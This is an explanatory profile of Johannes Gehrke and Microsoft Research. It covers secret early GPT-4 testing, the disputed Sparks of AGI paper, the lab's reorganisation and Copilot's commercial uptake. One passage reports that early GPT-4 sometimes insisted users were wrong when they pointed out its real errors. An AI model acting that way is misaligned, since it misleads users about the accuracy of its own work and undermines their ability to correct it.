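Some of Gehrke's colleagues were probably already using GPT-4 in secret by the time of his Samsung slot in November 2022. Peter Lee's accounts of when they started differ. In a March 2023 podcast (Microsoft Research, 2023), he said they had been studying the model for more than half a year, which would put the start in September 2022 or earlier. In his 2024 keynote, he said they got it toward the end of 2022 and worked in secret for "several weeks". OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, so the secrecy probably lasted for months on either account. Lee may have been counting from the first demonstration he saw when he gave the earlier date.

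### What the researchers tested

Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, gave that demonstration with an early version codenamed Davinci 3. It answered questions from the AP biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit, and Lee recalled that it got a 5, the top score. He was more surprised that, when Brockman asked for explanations, the model wrote out chains of cause and effect that ruled out the wrong answers one at a time. Lee thought of machine learning as a way to find correlations, whereas medicine depends on causes. He asked Eric Horvitz, sitting next to him, where the analysis was coming from, and Horvitz had no idea. But biology textbooks are full of such explanations, and the model had presumably trained on many of them.

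It isn't clear how many people had access. Ashley Llorens, who hosted the podcast and works at Microsoft Research, said that he, Lee and a number of colleagues did. Gehrke presumably did too, since he is an author of the paper that followed. Lee called Altman and his OpenAI colleagues the instigators. Lee said they wanted to understand early on what the model would mean for fields such as medicine and education, and that they let the researchers explore freely.

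Much of Lee's own testing was in medicine. GPT-4 was good at paperwork, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. It could do basic calculus but made elementary errors in statistics. When Zak Kohane of Harvard Medical School gave it problems about correlation, it repeatedly failed to square a term. When users pointed out a mistake, it sometimes replied that they were wrong. The researchers routinely gave its answers to a second copy of GPT-4, which readily spotted errors, including those of human doctors.

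Lee said that almost all of Microsoft Research's work involves outside researchers, and that this was really the first time it had done core research in secret. He gave "various reasons" for the secrecy. An obvious one is that the model belonged to OpenAI, which hadn't released it. The secrecy became awkward once ChatGPT came out and academics began to study its safety, because the researchers working on GPT-4's safeguards in Bing were some of the people who knew most about the newer model, and they couldn't share what they knew.

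### The Sparks paper and its critics

Microsoft published the results in March 2023 as *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Gehrke is one of 14 authors, listed alphabetically, so his position doesn't indicate his share of the work. According to Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023), the paper called GPT-4 "a significant step towards AGI" and claimed the model could solve new and difficult tasks in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law, psychology and more.

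In a May 2023 New York Times article, *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, Metz describes a test in which the researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs on the book in three rows, with space between them. Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance* quotes the end of the answer, which puts the nail on the bottle cap with the flat end down and the point up.

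That is sensible advice, and GPT-4 probably didn't copy it, since few people can have written about stacking these particular objects. But it added that the nail's sharp tip would keep the nail from rolling or sliding off the bottle, which is wrong because the tip is in the air. It's easy to miss a wrong reason for a correct position when you read a striking example and don't score each step.

Critics objected to the paper's informality. One, quoted in the Khaleej Times version of Metz's article, noted that the paper itself described its approach as subjective and informal. More seriously, according to the article, outside experts couldn't verify the paper's claims because they didn't have the early version of GPT-4 that the researchers had tested. That version had not yet been fine-tuned (trained further) to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted content.

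Microsoft replied that the public version was less powerful than the one its researchers had tested. This could well be true, and would explain why outsiders might get worse results. But it also means no failure of the public model could count against the paper. Lee said the early model made up information less and less over the months of testing, so two researchers who tried the same question at different times may have been testing different versions.

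In 2024 Lee conceded that the paper was "somewhat edgy or even controversial", which he said was because the researchers couldn't explain where the model's abilities came from. That is a separate problem from reproducibility, since a result can be solid before anyone can explain it, as long as other people can reproduce it. Microsoft did more about reproducibility by sharing models. In its review of 2023, Microsoft Research reported that it had given more than 190 lead researchers at over 100 institutions access to leading models. They could test how well those models reasoned, but presumably couldn't test the early GPT-4.

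The same review said it wasn't yet clear whether people were seeing sparks of AGI, which is more cautious than the paper's title. Bubeck and Lee told Metz they chose the title because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination. The study was valuable as an early report on a model that hardly anyone else could use, but it was weak evidence for a claim about general intelligence.

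### Who changed the direction of research

Lee expected large language models to disrupt his organisation. He compared them with 3D computer graphics, which one of Microsoft Research's first three groups studied in 1991. That research succeeded so well that it moved into industry, and Microsoft Research no longer has a graphics group of that kind. He thought research on language models would also start to fade over the next decade, as they became ordinary infrastructure.

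In March 2023, he said that Microsoft Research would focus on five areas of AI in the meantime. All five have roots in work from before GPT-4.

| Area | What it covers | Earlier work at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| AI and society | Jobs, regulation and unequal access, as well as responsible AI | Internal responsible AI rules from 2019 |
| "Physics of AGI" | What large models can do, where they fail and how they improve with size | Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, 2021 |
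| Copilots | How people can work with a model every day | Gehrke's talk on large models and software development, June 2022 |
| AI for science | Discoveries in physics, chemistry, biology and astronomy | The AI4Science initiative, July 2022 |
| New kinds of model | For example, VALL-E, which imitates a voice from a three-second recording | The workshop on efficient models, October 2022 |

Microsoft Research published a blog post about AI4Science in July 2022, before its researchers had GPT-4 by either account of the dates, although Lee's keynote presented AI4Science as a response to what GPT-4 and other large language models had made possible in science. GPT-4 probably made these areas more urgent and drew more people into them, but it didn't start them. Gehrke's 2022 talks fit the new priorities well, so he didn't need to change direction, but the talks don't show that he set those priorities.

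Lee was the person most clearly in charge. He headed the whole organisation and announced the five areas, although he said "we" had identified them. The only person he named was Bubeck, who was leading the work on the physics of AGI. MediaPost's *Microsoft Research Suggests AI Shows Signs of Human Reasoning* reported in May 2023 that Bubeck would run one of the reorganised research labs. Gehrke was still director in Redmond at the time and would normally have had some say in a change that affected his lab, but there is no public evidence of what he said or decided.

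Nadella was also pushing for change, though he wanted products more than papers. In 2023, The Information reported in *How Microsoft's Stumbles Led to Its OpenAI Alliance* that Microsoft had been very slow to commercialise its AI research, according to three employees involved in the effort. A group of the company's AI researchers had told Nadella the year before that Google and Apple were ahead in using certain types of AI in major products, such as voice assistants. Nadella had repeatedly complained to colleagues that research wasn't becoming products fast enough.

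Lee has suggested one reason why a large company might be slow. In *Microsoft research chief on the importance of self-disruption*, Albergotti (2025) quotes him as saying that company researchers harm the business if they disrupt their own company, but get blamed for missing the disruption if a competitor does it first.

Noise suppression was slow to reach Microsoft's products, though it threatened none of them. Ivan Tashev, an audio researcher, told Gehrke in an episode of Microsoft Research's *What's Your Story* that his group's neural network beat the older methods as soon as they tried it, in 2013 or 2014. The first such network reached Teams in 2020, after about four years of work with the product team. Tashev said it had to be reliable with any sound a user might produce, as well as small and fast. Gehrke, who knew the problem from the product side, added that the tools for sending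 a model to users' devices, or shrinking it to run there, had mostly not existed early on. The Information's sources were right about the slow pace, at least in this case, but the cause was engineering more than fear of disruption.

Ranveer Chandra, a networking researcher, had moved to a product group to turn his farming research into a product and later returned to Microsoft Research. In Microsoft Research's October 2023 episode, he told Gehrke, the host, that working with him was one of the reasons he came back. Chandra may have said this partly to be polite, and he also wanted to do more AI research on farming, but his remark suggests that Gehrke helped bring back a senior researcher who knew how to ship a product.

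### Gehrke's move and his podcast

Gehrke left the directorship in autumn 2023. He still introduced himself as lab director in the 19 October podcast episode, but by the next episode, on 16 November, Desney Tan was managing director of the Redmond lab. Tan had previously run Microsoft Health Futures, a research lab for medicine and the life sciences. Gehrke therefore directed the Redmond lab throughout the GPT-4 study and for about half a year after the paper appeared.

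Neither Gehrke nor Microsoft seems to have publicly explained the move or said much about his work on the Copilots' models and infrastructure. It probably involved adapting and testing OpenAI's models and making them run efficiently. It was also close to his earlier work, because Copilot in Office finds a user's files, emails and chats through the Microsoft Graph, which began as his Office Graph.

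Gehrke stayed connected to the researchers through Microsoft Research's podcast *What's Your Story*. He hosted all eight episodes, which ran between October 2023 and August 2024. He mostly asked colleagues about their lives and careers, but he came back several times to how research becomes a product.

In Microsoft Research's episode with Tan, Gehrke said solving an important problem is often worth much more than finding a use for a deep technology that few people care about. He also wondered whether a question that takes months or years to test might be a poor choice of research when the field is changing so fast. Tan disagreed, saying creativity can get around most such obstacles. Gehrke's suggestion makes sense for someone who wants to ship products, but applied strictly it would rule out much of the work that a research lab can do and a product group can't.

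Gehrke was also open about failures. In Microsoft Research's August 2024 episode with Emre Kiciman, he said that the company's very valuable prototypes sometimes "get stuck in the middle" and never become a business, even when they have fans who want to contribute. Kiciman had built one such prototype, a search page that let friends rearrange results for each other, and about 10,000 people outside Microsoft had tried it. To run it for everyone, Microsoft would have had to retrieve a user's past changes within a tenth of a second, and it didn't have the infrastructure. Gehrke thought this sounded like an exciting research problem. He often responded to slow commercialisation by building better infrastructure, which fits the job he took at Copilot.

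He said less about where AI was heading. He told Tan that the rate of change was perhaps unprecedented, with models beating benchmarks in a quarter of the expected time, and mentioned that OpenAI was talking about AGI. In Microsoft Research's February 2024 episode with Nicole Forsgren, he said that current AI systems "can be nearly intelligent", then added "or it is intelligent". The remark was an aside about why he fell in love with computing, though it sounds close to the claim in the Sparks paper. He doesn't appear to have spoken publicly about catastrophic risk or regulation.

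In the March 2023 podcast, Lee said he thought AI at or beyond human level was increasingly inevitable, perhaps in much less than five years. He also thought it would be a mistake for regulators to impose rules on GPT-4's use in medicine yet, because nobody knew how to validate such a general system. He wanted the medical profession to write its own rules. He was right that methods for checking narrow medical software don't transfer easily, but that difficulty is also a reason for caution, and Microsoft had a commercial interest in selling the technology to hospitals.

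### How Copilot has sold

Businesses have been slow to pay for the product Gehrke moved to. Kahn reported in May 2026 that about 20 million people paid for Copilot, less than 4.5% of the 450 million customers of Microsoft's office suite. That number had grown by about a third in the first four months of the year. At the list price of $30 a month, these users would bring in $7.2 billion a year, about a fifth of the $37 billion a year that Microsoft's whole AI business was on pace to earn, though big customers may well pay less.

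Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, told Kahn that Copilot adoption was accelerating. He blamed some of the earlier trouble on using one name for both the consumer and the business product, and on rewarding salespeople for pushing a basic version as well as the premium one that customers valued. Karl Keirstead, an analyst at the bank UBS, agreed that more customers now saw the value of Copilot but didn't think enough people were paying for it to satisfy investors.

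None of this is a good measure of Gehrke's work, since he had no obvious role in naming or selling Copilot. The quality of its models is closer to his job. By early 2025 many businesses preferred Anthropic's Claude for complex tasks while Copilot still ran only on GPT, but someone more senior probably chose the supplier. Gehrke's work on infrastructure may matter more to Microsoft now that AI agents do longer tasks. When agents run on another company's model, Microsoft pays for every token (a small piece of text) they process. Microsoft has started to limit how much a monthly licence covers and to charge customers for extra use.
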